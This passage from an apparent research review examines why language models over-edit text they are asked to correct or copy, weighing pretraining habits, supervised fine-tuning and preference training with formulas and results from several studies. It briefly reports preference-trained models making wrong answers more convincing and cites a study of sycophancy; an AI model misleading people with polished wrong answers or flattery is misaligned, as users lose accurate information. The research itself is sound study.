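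A larger comparison shows the same pattern. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) introduced SEEDA, a collection of human ratings of corrections, with one set based on individual edits and another on sentences. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compares the rankings from these ratings with rankings from automatic scores. In both sets, people ranked human-written fluency corrections first and GPT-3.5 second. ERRANT, a standard program that counts edits matching a reference, ranked them 14th and 12th. SURE, a reward-based score, produced the same top two as the human ratings. Training a corrector to maximize such a score would probably push it toward fluent rewriting.

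The human-written corrections ranked first, which shows that raters don't just prefer the style of chatbots. This ranking also fits the view of Sakaguchi and colleagues that minimal corrections can leave sentences that native speakers find unacceptable. But fluency corrections differ from minimal ones in quality as well as size. For prose, nobody appears to have tested directly whether raters favour the larger of two corrections that fix the same errors equally well, so the claim that they do is an inference.

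### When raters are asked about preservation

When Zhu and colleagues asked developers which of two working repairs was easier to review or more faithful to the original, the majority nearly always chose the smaller one. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to make smaller repairs, reports a similar result for 50 bugs from real Java projects. Three annotators with doctorates in computer science were told to choose whichever of two repairs best kept the original intent and avoided unnecessary changes. Each annotator's choices agreed well with a rule that always picks the repair with fewer changed characters (Cohen's kappa between 0.65 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

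So people do not always reward large edits. When told to look for unnecessary changes, they can spot them and object, so a developer could in principle collect preference data that teaches restraint. But those instructions largely determined the answers, which weakens the result as evidence against the preference-training view. A rater who is simply asked for the better response has no such guidance. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, for instance, participants just chose the response they preferred or declared a tie.

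Even an instruction to preserve the meaning may not be enough. Coyne and colleagues gave one, and their raters still approved of the added public transportation. The raters seem to have judged whether the new sentence said what the writer probably meant, which is a much looser test than whether it kept what the writer wrote. Code and prose may also differ here. A reviewer has to read every changed line of a code repair, so extra changes take more of the reviewer's time, whereas a smoother paragraph is easier to read than the original.

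### Heavy rewriting without human preferences

Supervised fine-tuning could also teach over-editing, without any comparison of answers. If the examples mostly pair a rough text with a thoroughly rewritten one, the model should learn that editing means rewriting. Ordinary supervised training also does little to encourage restraint because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it gives the model no explicit signal about which tokens to preserve and which to change.

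*RewriteLM* shows how such examples are produced. Shu and colleagues kept Wikipedia revisions that made substantial changes, added synthetic rewrites, and discarded pairs in which the two texts differed less than expected. For their test set, they told human rewriters to preserve the content but aim for "maximum word change". These choices were sensible for a rewriting tool, but a general chatbot trained on such data might also make large changes when asked for light correction.

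The paper compares versions of one model, PaLM 2, trained in several ways, so the results partly show the effect of the data. The table gives the average edit ratio, which is the number of word changes divided by the length of the original. These ratios seem to be on a different scale from those the paper gives for its training data, so they are useful mainly for comparisons within the table.

| Training of PaLM 2 | All requests | "Make it more formal" | "Paraphrase this" |
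|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca data) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Rewriting examples | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Then reinforcement learning, general reward model | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Then reinforcement learning, reward model also trained on rewriting rules | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The model trained on rewriting examples edited twice as much overall as the one trained on general instructions, but it changed less when asked for a more formal tone or a paraphrase. Examples of heavy rewriting therefore did not make it rewrite everything heavily. The overall increase must come from other requests, many of which asked for elaboration or added details. The average output grew from 0.85 to 1.61 times the length of the original.

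The last row is closer to the preference-training explanation, but with rules in place of the rater. Shu and colleagues gave an output a quality score of zero if it changed too little, altered the meaning, or failed to shorten or expand the text as requested. They trained the reward model on pairs of good and bad outputs. After reinforcement learning with this reward, the model changed more of the text in paraphrases and the same amount in formal rewrites.

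Reinforcement learning may have made the model worse at correcting sentences. On JFLEG, the model fine-tuned on rewriting examples alone scored 40.4 on GLEU, a measure of overlap with human corrections, about the same as returning every sentence unchanged (40.5). After reinforcement learning with the rule-based reward, the score fell to 22.9. Shu and colleagues conclude that their model did not lose its ability to handle single sentences, but this result suggests otherwise. They do not report how much the model changed those sentences, so over-editing is the most likely reason for the drop but not a confirmed one. The rules were designed to penalize small edits, so the experiment shows what a reward for visible change can do, but not whether human raters reward such change.

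Supervised training on ordinary human corrections should teach a model more restraint than preference training does. The editors who wrote the references for *JFLEG* aimed for natural-sounding text, yet in a sample of 100 sentence pairs, 69% of the corrections contained a minimal edit and only 25% a fluency edit. But people who judged corrections of JFLEG sentences for Coyne and colleagues rated the GPT models well above such references. This gives some support to the preference-training view, because a model trained to please those raters would change more of the text than one that imitated the editors. Human editors aren't always restrained, though. The crowd workers in the experiment by Sakaguchi and colleagues edited heavily when given the fluency instruction.

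Reinforcement learning can also enlarge edits without human judgments. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) describes training a model to repair programs in Python and Verilog, a hardware design language, with a reward for correctness alone. As training went on, the model fixed more programs but also made larger changes, and the edit cost, a measure of their size, rose above 0.6. The reward neither favoured nor penalized large edits. An increase in over-editing after reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself show that human preferences are the cause. Researchers would also have to show that the reward is higher for a heavy correction than for a light one that fixes the same errors.

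## How the two causes could combine, and what each predicts

Both explanations can be true. A model enters preference training with some chance of making each unnecessary edit, and the training then raises or lowers that chance. The formula for the best possible result of preference training combines the initial probability, which comes from earlier training, with the reward, which comes from the raters' choices.

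### Adding up the causes

For a single request, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the probability after preference training, and R(y) the reward. Most papers write β for the strength of the penalty, which the earlier formula called λ. Training maximizes

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where both sums run over all possible answers and the second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best solution. Giving answer y slightly more probability changes the total at the rate

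R(y) − β (log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1)

At the best solution this rate is the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would still improve the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and rearranging gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + constant

which is the earlier formula in new notation, π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring answer, so the starting model's tendencies no longer matter. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same solution to build DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model.

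Now suppose a sentence contains an acceptable but unusual phrase, and the model can either copy it or replace it with a more common one. Subtracting the equation for the copy from the equation for the edit removes the constant:

log-odds of editing after training = log-odds of editing before + (R(edit) − R(copy)) / β

The log-odds of editing are the natural logarithm of the chance of editing divided by the chance of copying. If the starting model edits 5% of the time, its log-odds are ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94. If the edit's reward is 0.3 higher than the copy's, raters choose the edit 57% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. With a β of 0.1, training adds 3 to the log-odds, which brings them to about 0.06 and the chance of editing to 51%. With a β of 0.3, training adds only 1, and the chance of editing is 12.5%.

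The starting model's habits therefore survive even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that at a β of 1, the trained model matches the raters' preferences only if the starting model had no preferences of its own. In the example, a model trained at a β of 1 would edit 6.6% of the time, although raters favoured the edit in 57% of their choices.

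If the starting model gives an edit zero probability, the edit stays impossible however high its reward. An edit it makes one time in 10,000 would rise to only about 0.2% in the first example. So preference training can't be the whole cause of over-editing, at least when the penalty is this strong. The model has to learn to make the edit occasionally at some earlier stage before raters can reward it.

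### Why a tuned model alone cannot reveal the cause

Many combinations of starting habits and rewards lead to the same behaviour. All the models in this table had a β of 0.1.

| Chance of editing before | Reward for the edit minus reward for the copy | Raters choosing the edit | Chance of editing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.465 | 61% | 51% |
| 5% | 0.300 | 57% | 51% |
| 30% | 0.090 | 52% | 51% |
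| 80% | −0.133 | 47% | 51% |

In the first row, preference training causes nearly all of the over-editing. In the last row, the raters slightly preferred the copy, so preference training reduced over-editing that the model already did. Someone who tested only the finished models could not tell these two cases apart.

Comparing each finished model with its starting point would distinguish them. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on correcting for annotators' biases, defines a model's tilt toward a feature as β times the change in log-odds since the start of preference training. For the second row, the tilt is 0.1 × (0.06 + 2.94) = 0.3, which equals the reward difference.

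In practice, the starting model has usually had supervised fine-tuning already, so its habits do not come from pretraining alone. If a base model edits 1% of the time and supervised fine-tuning raises that to 5%, the full sum is −4.60 from pretraining, plus 1.65 from supervised fine-tuning, plus 3 from preference training. Separating all three requires testing the base model as well, and how much it edits also depends on the worked examples in its prompt.

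The other complication is that a tilt does not prove that anyone expressed a preference. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under mild conditions, the difference between any two models can be written as a reward that would turn one into the other. The paper does this for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, although neither was developed from the other. A change in log-odds across supervised fine-tuning can also look like a reward for editing, even though no rater compared answers at that stage.

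### Typicality bias

The sum above treats the starting model and the raters as independent, but they may favour the same wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute tuned models' tendency to repeat a few stock answers to typicality bias, the raters' preference for familiar text. They draw on psychological findings that people come to like what they encounter often and that easily processed text seems truer and better.

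*Verbalized Sampling* treats the reward as the sum of an answer's real usefulness, u(y), and a bonus for being typical:

R(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here the starting model's log-probability measures typicality, and α is the strength of the bias. To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

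This is good evidence that raters' choices correlate with a base model's probabilities. It is weaker evidence of a bias, since two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The same objection applies to a second check, in which five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. Those comparisons were not matched for correctness, so the answers could differ in that too.

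Putting this reward into the formula for the trained model gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp([u(y) + α log π₀(y)] / β)

Since exp((α/β) log π₀(y)) is π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, this simplifies to

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

With any positive α, the exponent 1 + α/β is greater than 1, so training exaggerates the starting model's differences in probability. If an edit and a copy are equally useful, training multiplies the log-odds of editing by this exponent. When α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the odds are squared. Odds of 7 to 3 in favour of editing become 49 to 9, and the chance of editing rises from 70% to 84%. But odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 361, and the chance falls from 5% to 0.3%.

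Typicality bias in this form therefore increases editing only where the starting model already gave the edit a higher probability than copying. That is the exception in correction, where the model usually gives copying a much higher probability. The bias would make the model's stray substitutions rarer and its habitual ones more consistent. It would not change which of two equally useful answers is more probable, so a system that always returned its most probable answer would edit exactly as before.

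### Raters who ignore the original

This conclusion depends on what raters find typical. In the formula, π₀(y) is the probability of an answer given the request, which includes the writer's text. A rater who reads two corrected paragraphs without looking back at the original may instead respond to how familiar each one sounds on its own. The bonus is then α log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the text when no original is present, and the equation becomes

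log-odds after = log-odds before + (α/β) × log[p(edit) / p(copy)]

again assuming that the two are equally useful. Suppose the common phrase is 100 times as probable as the unusual one in ordinary writing. That is not an extreme ratio, since it was 1,300 for the two Chinese cities in the example from Zhou and colleagues. If α equals β, training multiplies the odds of editing by 100.

| Chance of editing before | After, if raters favour what is likely given the original | After, if raters favour what is likely on its own |
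|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 84% |
| 30% | 16% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.6% |

So the same bias can nearly eliminate unnecessary edits or make them the usual outcome, depending on whether raters consult the source. The HelpSteer estimate does not show which case is more realistic, because it is not specific to editing requests. The raters in the study by Coyne and colleagues seem closer to the second case.

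The figures in the table are also larger than the estimates of α support. The HelpSteer analysis used the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the answer. For two answers of 30 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.57/30, or 0.019, on the total. With a β of 0.1, the exponent is then 1.19 rather than 2, and raters who ignored the original would raise a 5% chance of editing to about 11%. In a text of 300 tokens, they would raise it only to 5.4%. Typicality bias of the measured size could add to over-editing, but it would have little effect on one phrase in a long text.

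Pretraining may also influence the reward even if the raters are unbiased, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models built on Gemma or Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Llama, by the same developer and with the same preference data, favoured "Freedom". The pretrained models' probabilities showed a similar split, which persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. Their study concerns words about values, so it's only a guess that reward models also inherit a preference for common wording. If they do, a rise in over-editing during preference training could come partly from pretraining.

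An experiment on short stories gives some reason to doubt that typicality bias contributes much to over-editing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They had each version write stories, then measured surprise per token, or how improbable the text was under a base model from the other family. After supervised fine-tuning, surprise was 9.2% below its starting level for OLMo-2 and 24.9% below for Zephyr. After DPO, it was 7.0% and 24.0% below the starting level, so by this measure preference training made the stories slightly less predictable.

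They also had every version judge pairs of stories written by the other model family. If preference training had taught the models to value typical writing, the later versions should have favoured the more predictable story more often. None of the estimates showed this preference growing by as much as one percentage point, although growth of about five points remained possible for the pairs that differed most. The models were small and were tested on ten story prompts, and a model's judgments may not match what its training rewarded. Still, supervised fine-tuning looks like a plausible cause of effects that researchers often attribute to preference training.

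### Predictions that could separate the accounts

A finished model's rate of editing doesn't show which account is right, so testing them requires different predictions about something else, such as when over-editing appears, which words the model changes and how it responds to a different request.

Supervised fine-tuning does little to distinguish the two accounts, because its effect depends on the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this stage can make a model's answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. Over-editing should likewise rise or fall with the examples, whichever account is right about the other stages.

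Reinforcement learning on checkable results does not separate the two causes well either. Two repairs that both pass the tests get the same reward, so in the formula their relative odds stay the same. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports that equal rewards and a weak penalty tend to produce a target distribution concentrated on few answers. That would favour whatever kind of repair the starting model made most often. Larger repairs can also become more likely if they pass more often. If 60% of a model's rewrites pass and 30% of its small fixes do, training with a weak penalty can roughly double the odds of a rewrite. That might be why edits grew in the *QiMeng-PRepair* experiment.

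The style of the edits looks more promising. The fluency prior should pull text toward common human wording, while preference training should pull it toward whatever raters reward, which may be a polished style that few people write in. But whether a change in style counts as a move toward human writing or away from it depends on which human writing serves as the standard. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*. The distance in style from the human continuations rose from 0.25 for the base model to 0.41 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.53 after DPO. Yet the final version's style was close to that of amateur fiction.

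Telling a model to preserve the original changes both terms of the sum. It makes copying more probable even before preference training, and it should also change the reward, because people who look for unnecessary changes object to them. Every account therefore predicts less over-editing, so the edits the model still makes are more informative. Replacing an unusual phrase with more common wording suggests the fluency prior, but adding a clause or reorganizing a paragraph does not.

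Text that needs no correction can also help distinguish the two causes. If it already uses common wording, the fluency prior leads to few changes, but a model trained to show visible improvement might still edit it.

The table lists what each account predicts if it describes the main cause of over-editing. The last column gives the predictions if raters' typicality bias strengthens a habit from pretraining.

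| What to observe | Pretraining | Preference training | Typicality bias added to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | They replace acceptable but unusual wording, even after examples of light correction | They mostly copy acceptable wording | They make the same replacements as under pretraining alone, but less regularly than tuned models |
| Effect of supervised fine-tuning | Little change, or a fall if the examples show restraint | No rise, unless the examples are heavy rewrites | Depends on the examples |
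| Effect of preference training | Little change | A clear rise, including edits that were rare before | Likely edits become more regular and unlikely ones rarer; if raters ignore the original, edits toward common wording rise generally |
| Effect of reinforcement learning on checkable results | A rise only if larger edits succeed more often | The same | The same |
| Style that edits move toward | Common human wording | Whatever raters reward, such as polish or fuller content | Wording that the base model already finds likely |
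| Preservation instruction | Fewer edits, with slips remaining at unusual words | A large drop, if raters judged such requests | Fewer edits, with regular slips remaining at the same unusual words |
| Text that needs no change | Few changes, mostly to unusual wording | Changes even to ordinary prose, and additions | The same unusual phrases change in nearly every sample |

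## Whether models alter text before preference training

If pretraining causes over-editing, base models should already replace unusual wording, even when the prompt includes examples of restrained editing. The most direct test is to tell a model to repeat a sentence exactly, so that any change is an over-edit. Researchers have run this test on both base and tuned versions of the same models.

### Repeating a sentence that contains an error

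The Resisting Correction test came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning tasks and how models performed on them. Each Resisting Correction prompt starts with an instruction to repeat the input, followed by a few example sentences, each with an identical copy. It ends with a new sentence, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions", and the start of its copy, which breaks off just before the misspelled word. The model should continue with "prios", not "priors".

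The dataset has 7,344 of these items. Some contain a misspelling, some a plural in place of a singular, and some a famous quotation with one word changed. An item counts as right if the model gives the faithful word a higher probability than the corrected word, so the model does not have to write anything. Guessing would score 50%. Crowd workers who checked a sample of at least 50 items agreed with the official answer every time.

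This test is as easy to run on a base model as on a tuned one, because the prompt already looks like a text to continue. But the score doesn't show how often a model would alter text. A model that gave the faithful word a 60% chance and the corrected word 40% on every item would score 100%, yet it would choose the corrected word on 40% of items if it sampled from those probabilities. The model also starts from a perfect copy of everything before the error and has only one alternative to choose from, so the test can't detect added clauses or reworded sentences. And most of the words altered in the test items are plain mistakes, which are more likely to prompt a change than an odd but acceptable phrase is.

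The fault also occurs when a model writes freely. McKenzie and colleagues show GPT-4 correcting the misspelling in its reply to one of these prompts.

### Base models of different sizes

Small base models usually repeated the altered word correctly, and larger ones failed more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models with more training rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. However, accuracy showed signs of recovering among the larger models in Google's PaLM series, Meta's OPT, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, although Chinchilla was the only series whose largest model did better than its smallest. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models copy. The results are still relevant here because the models had no training on human preferences.

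Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) give exact accuracies for PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The last column shows the accuracy when they put a worked example, including its answer, before the standard prompt.

| Parameters | Standard prompt | With one worked item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| 8 billion | 72.8% | 90.9% |
| 62 billion | 76.7% | 96.6% |
| 540 billion | 82.7% | 98.4% |

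With the standard prompt, the largest model favoured the corrected word on 17.3% of items, even though the prompt included an explicit instruction to copy exactly and examples of doing so. This is direct evidence that pretraining alone can make a model favour a correction over the text it should reproduce.

The worked item cut that error rate to 1.6%. A likely reason is that the examples in the standard prompt are ordinary, correct sentences, which fit both copying a sentence exactly and correcting any errors in it. The worked item contains an error that the copy preserves, which rules out correction. Much of the failure therefore probably came from the ambiguous prompt, and the model could write the unusual word once the prompt made clear that it should.

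McKenzie and colleagues gave three series of base models up to 72 worked examples. Accuracy rose at first but fell at the two largest numbers of examples. They call this result unexpected and do not explain it.

Wei and colleagues also showed PaLM one example of written reasoning and had it reason the same way before answering. They checked the answer it wrote instead of comparing two probabilities. The 62-billion-parameter model was right on 99.3% of items and the largest on 98.1%, so base models could also preserve the error in their own output. The smallest model was right on 0.8%, probably because it was too small to reason this way.

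### Why accuracy can fall and then recover

Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest that performance falls and recovers because each task contains an easier distractor task, here writing the most likely continuation. In their account, small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models do the real one. This doesn't fit Resisting Correction well, because the smallest PaLM model scored 92.6% on it, far above chance.

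A better explanation is that models learn both to copy and to recognize likely wording, but at different rates. Suppose that without the original sentence in its prompt, a model assigns "priors" r times the probability of "prios", and that including the original multiplies the odds of "prios" over "priors" by c. The odds of a faithful copy are then c/r. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | r (pull toward the common word) | c (strength of copying) | Odds of a faithful copy |
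|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 100 | 5 to 1 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 500 | 1 to 4 |
| Large | 5,000 | 50,000 | 10 to 1 |

The small model has barely learned that "prios" is a misspelling, so even weak copying is enough to reproduce it. The medium model has learned spelling faster than copying. The large model has the strongest tendency to write the common word, but it copies well enough to overcome that tendency. If this is right, the fluency prior can keep growing while models alter less and less text, and a current model that copies almost perfectly may still have a strong prior. The prior would then affect the output mainly when the request allows changes.

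### The same models during pretraining

Comparing models of different sizes can mislead if they were also trained on different amounts of text. The smallest PaLM model, for instance, was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, avoided this problem by using Pythia, a set of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Pythia's developers also published checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. Michaelov and Bergen ran Resisting Correction on eight checkpoints of each model, the earliest after 4 billion tokens.

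In a regression over all 64 checkpoints, copying accuracy rose with the number of parameters (t = 5.13) and training tokens (t = 5.63), both with p below 0.001. Base models in this family therefore generally altered less text when they were larger or trained on more tokens, which is the opposite of the contest's main finding. The exception was the 12-billion-parameter model, which was among the best at the task before its accuracy fell late in training.

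McKenzie and colleagues ran a similar check on base models from Anthropic, using 15 checkpoints of each. At most sizes, accuracy fell early in training and then jumped at about one billion tokens. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, kept improving after that but declined at the end of its 400 billion tokens. The first Pythia checkpoint comes after the one-billion-token point, which may be why the Pythia results show no early fall. Michaelov and Bergen point out that Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model did not decline late in training, so if large models do start to copy less faithfully, the size at which this begins varies between model families.

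Only the amount of pretraining changed between checkpoints, so no later stage can have caused the late declines. But the declines appeared in only two models. Michaelov and Bergen had one training run for each size and caution that a single model may have quirks. In their regression, they also found no clear sign that accuracy improves less with training in larger models (p = 0.104), and they say that confirming the pattern would require models larger than Pythia's.

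The same Pythia models did much worse on Memo Trap, another task from the contest. One of its prompts asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", where the familiar ending is "fonder". Accuracy fell with size (t = −10.05) and with training (t = −11.34), and it fell faster with training in the larger models (t = −9.71). Memo Trap gives the model no complete sentence to copy, so getting better at copying helps less against the growing tendency to write the familiar phrase. The two tasks suggest that pretraining strengthens both this tendency and the ability to reproduce unfamiliar wording. When these models had the original to copy, the ability usually grew faster than the tendency.

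### Base and tuned versions compared

The contest also tested three tuned series. Two came from Anthropic and had the same sizes as most of its base models.

For the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) series, Anthropic trained its base models to write text that a reward model scores highly. For the context-distilled series, it prompted the base model to act as a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot, then trained the model to give the same probabilities without that prompt. This also produces an assistant but uses no preference reward, so the series is a partial control for the effect of preferences. For the FeedME series, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models on model-written samples that people had rated highly.

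McKenzie and colleagues report that accuracy declined more strongly with model size in the RLHF and FeedME series. They conclude that fine-tuning models to follow instructions can make the problem worse, which surprised them because the task is to follow a simple instruction. This result is the most direct evidence that later training can increase the alteration of text. However, a tuned series could start above its base models in accuracy and fall further without ending far below them.

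If preferences were responsible, the RLHF models should have declined more than the context-distilled ones. McKenzie and colleagues tested both but mention a stronger decline only for the RLHF series. This suggests that context distillation had less effect, and so that learning to act as an assistant isn't the full explanation. But this is an inference from which results they chose to mention, and they don't quantify the difference.

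The prompt format is another problem, because both of Anthropic's tuned series were designed for dialogue input, but the organizers gave them the same plain prompts as the base models. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results. The mismatch matters less when comparing the two tuned series, since both had the same disadvantage.

The FeedME result is ambiguous for a different reason. The method is supervised fine-tuning, but people's ratings determined which samples went into it. If a(y) is the chance that raters approve of answer y, then a model that learns perfectly from the approved samples ends up with

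new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × a(y)

This has the same form as the optimal solution for preference training, with log a(y) as the reward and a β of 1. If raters approved 60% of the answers that corrected the word and 40% of those that copied it faithfully, training would multiply the odds of correcting by 1.5. So the FeedME models could have learned from raters' preferences to correct text. They could also have learned it without such a preference, because training on thousands of clean answers might make misspellings less probable even if no rater ever saw a request to copy a sentence.

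That ambiguity also affects the task's creators' view. In *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the organizers' announcement of the winners, they write that the tendency is often even stronger in OpenAI's InstructGPT models, so they suspect RLHF can worsen it. They probably used the FeedME series, in which case their observation concerns supervised training on selected samples, not reinforcement learning.

Some evidence also suggests that tuning strengthens copying. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) finds that when small language models give the final answer to an arithmetic problem, they largely copy a number from the written working. Base versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama already did this. In Gemma, instruction tuning made the answer depend more on the right number being in the working, raising a measure of this dependence from 0.34 to 0.54. But copying a number doesn't conflict with any preference for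 common wording, so tuning could strengthen this kind of copying and still make a model more likely to correct a misspelling.

### The task on reasoning models

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues used Resisting Correction to test three tuned models that can reason before answering: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They varied how long the models reasoned, using token budgets for Claude and built-in low, medium and high settings for the OpenAI models. All three repeated the sentences more accurately when they reasoned for longer.

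This shows that a model's initial tendency to correct an error is not fixed. Reasoning lets the model recheck the instruction and leave the error in place. But Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning, not the stage of training, so their result is consistent with the tendency coming from either pretraining or preference training. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Copying errors that have another cause

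Some failures to copy are unrelated to how likely the wording is. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and on turning lists of measurements into Python lists. All three failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones.

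The researchers had chosen strings with many repeated stretches. In a further test, they built strings of 1,000 symbols from a short repeating block and changed some symbols at random. The more of the repetition they left intact, the less accurately the models copied. Wen and colleagues think a model copies mainly by finding where the last few tokens occurred earlier and writing what came next. When a passage occurs several times, the model can continue from the wrong place. They attribute this to how models represent each token's position. Small models with a different representation learned to copy strings up to 1,000 times as long as those they had trained on. Fine-tuning an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, on the task did not solve the problem.

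These errors can be explained without the fluency prior or human preferences. In real documents, they would most likely appear as skipped or duplicated passages in repetitive text, such as a contract or a data file. They are a poor explanation for "prios" becoming "priors", since ordinary sentences rarely repeat the same context. But a study that counted every departure from the original as over-editing would include them.

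### The comparison that is still missing

A cleaner experiment would test one model on the same items after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. No published experiment is known to do this for the task of copying a given text. For correction, the closest experiment compared Baichuan2 with its chat version and found that the base model wrongly changed more of the correct sentences. This comparison does not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training.

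Researchers have the models they would need to test whether over-editing begins before preference training. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares the base, supervised, preference-trained and final versions of two open models, Tülu 3.1 and OLMo 2. It measures how well a model's justifications help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, the justifications became more helpful after supervised fine-tuning, then less helpful after preference training. The paper suggests that preference training made wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. That would fit the view that raters reward polish, but the result doesn't show whether models over-edit, because an answer to a mathematics problem has no original text to preserve.

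*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studies how deference to users develops across the training stages of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. It also notes that the Instruct version of OLMo 3 starts from the supervised checkpoint of the Think version, which Ai2, the developer, trained to reason before answering. A copying experiment that compared Instruct directly with the base model would therefore include the effects of that earlier training.

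Meta's Llama models are less suitable for answering this question. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) explains that Meta does not release checkpoints from between the base and instruct versions, so a difference between those two versions could come from instruction tuning, preference training, safety filtering or changes to the format of answers.

Other studies compare base and tuned models but don't directly measure whether the models alter text they are asked to correct or copy. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tests 18 open models, both base and tuned, on inputs with typos, but it uses tasks such as question answering, where silently correcting a typo does no harm. *ParaPO* (2025) finds that instruction tuning greatly reduces verbatim recitation of text memorized in pretraining, such as passages from books, which is different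 from copying text from the prompt. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares the style of text that base and tuned models generate, but doesn't ask them to correct or copy text.

Resisting Correction would suit the missing experiment because it directly measures the log-odds of correcting a word, so researchers could see how much each training stage adds to them. Researchers would also need items in which the unusual word is acceptable to apply the result to over-editing in general, because a model that corrects "prios" may still leave a deliberate but uncommon phrase alone.

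## Whether edits move text toward ordinary human writing

Copying tests show whether a model alters text, and the direction of its edits may help show why. The edits should move text toward common human wording if the fluency prior is mainly responsible, or toward a chatbot's style if later training is.

The weak point of this test is that a base model's most likely text is not an average human text. Suppose an essay has ten places where a writer can choose between two wordings, and 70% of writers choose the more common one at each place. The average essay has the common wording in seven places. An editor that always chose the more probable wording would use it in all ten, which fewer than 3% of writers would do if their choices were independent. With 50 such places, almost no one would. The fluency prior can therefore produce text that looks unlike human writing, even though each edit moves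 the text toward common usage.

Base models also differ from people when they sample their words instead of always choosing the most likely one. In *Narrative Flattening*, the study in which OLMo models continued stories from *The New Yorker*, Li and colleagues used a classifier to label each sentence's main emotion. It labeled about 47% of the base model's sentences as conflict, compared with about 20% of the human authors' sentences. The base model's style also varied about six times as much from story to story. Li and colleagues suggest that web text contains too much emotionally charged writing.

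Recent base models may have learned some of the assistant style in pretraining. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* notes that the training data of newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may include the output of other language models. It therefore treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example of a base model.

### Student essays revised by people and by models

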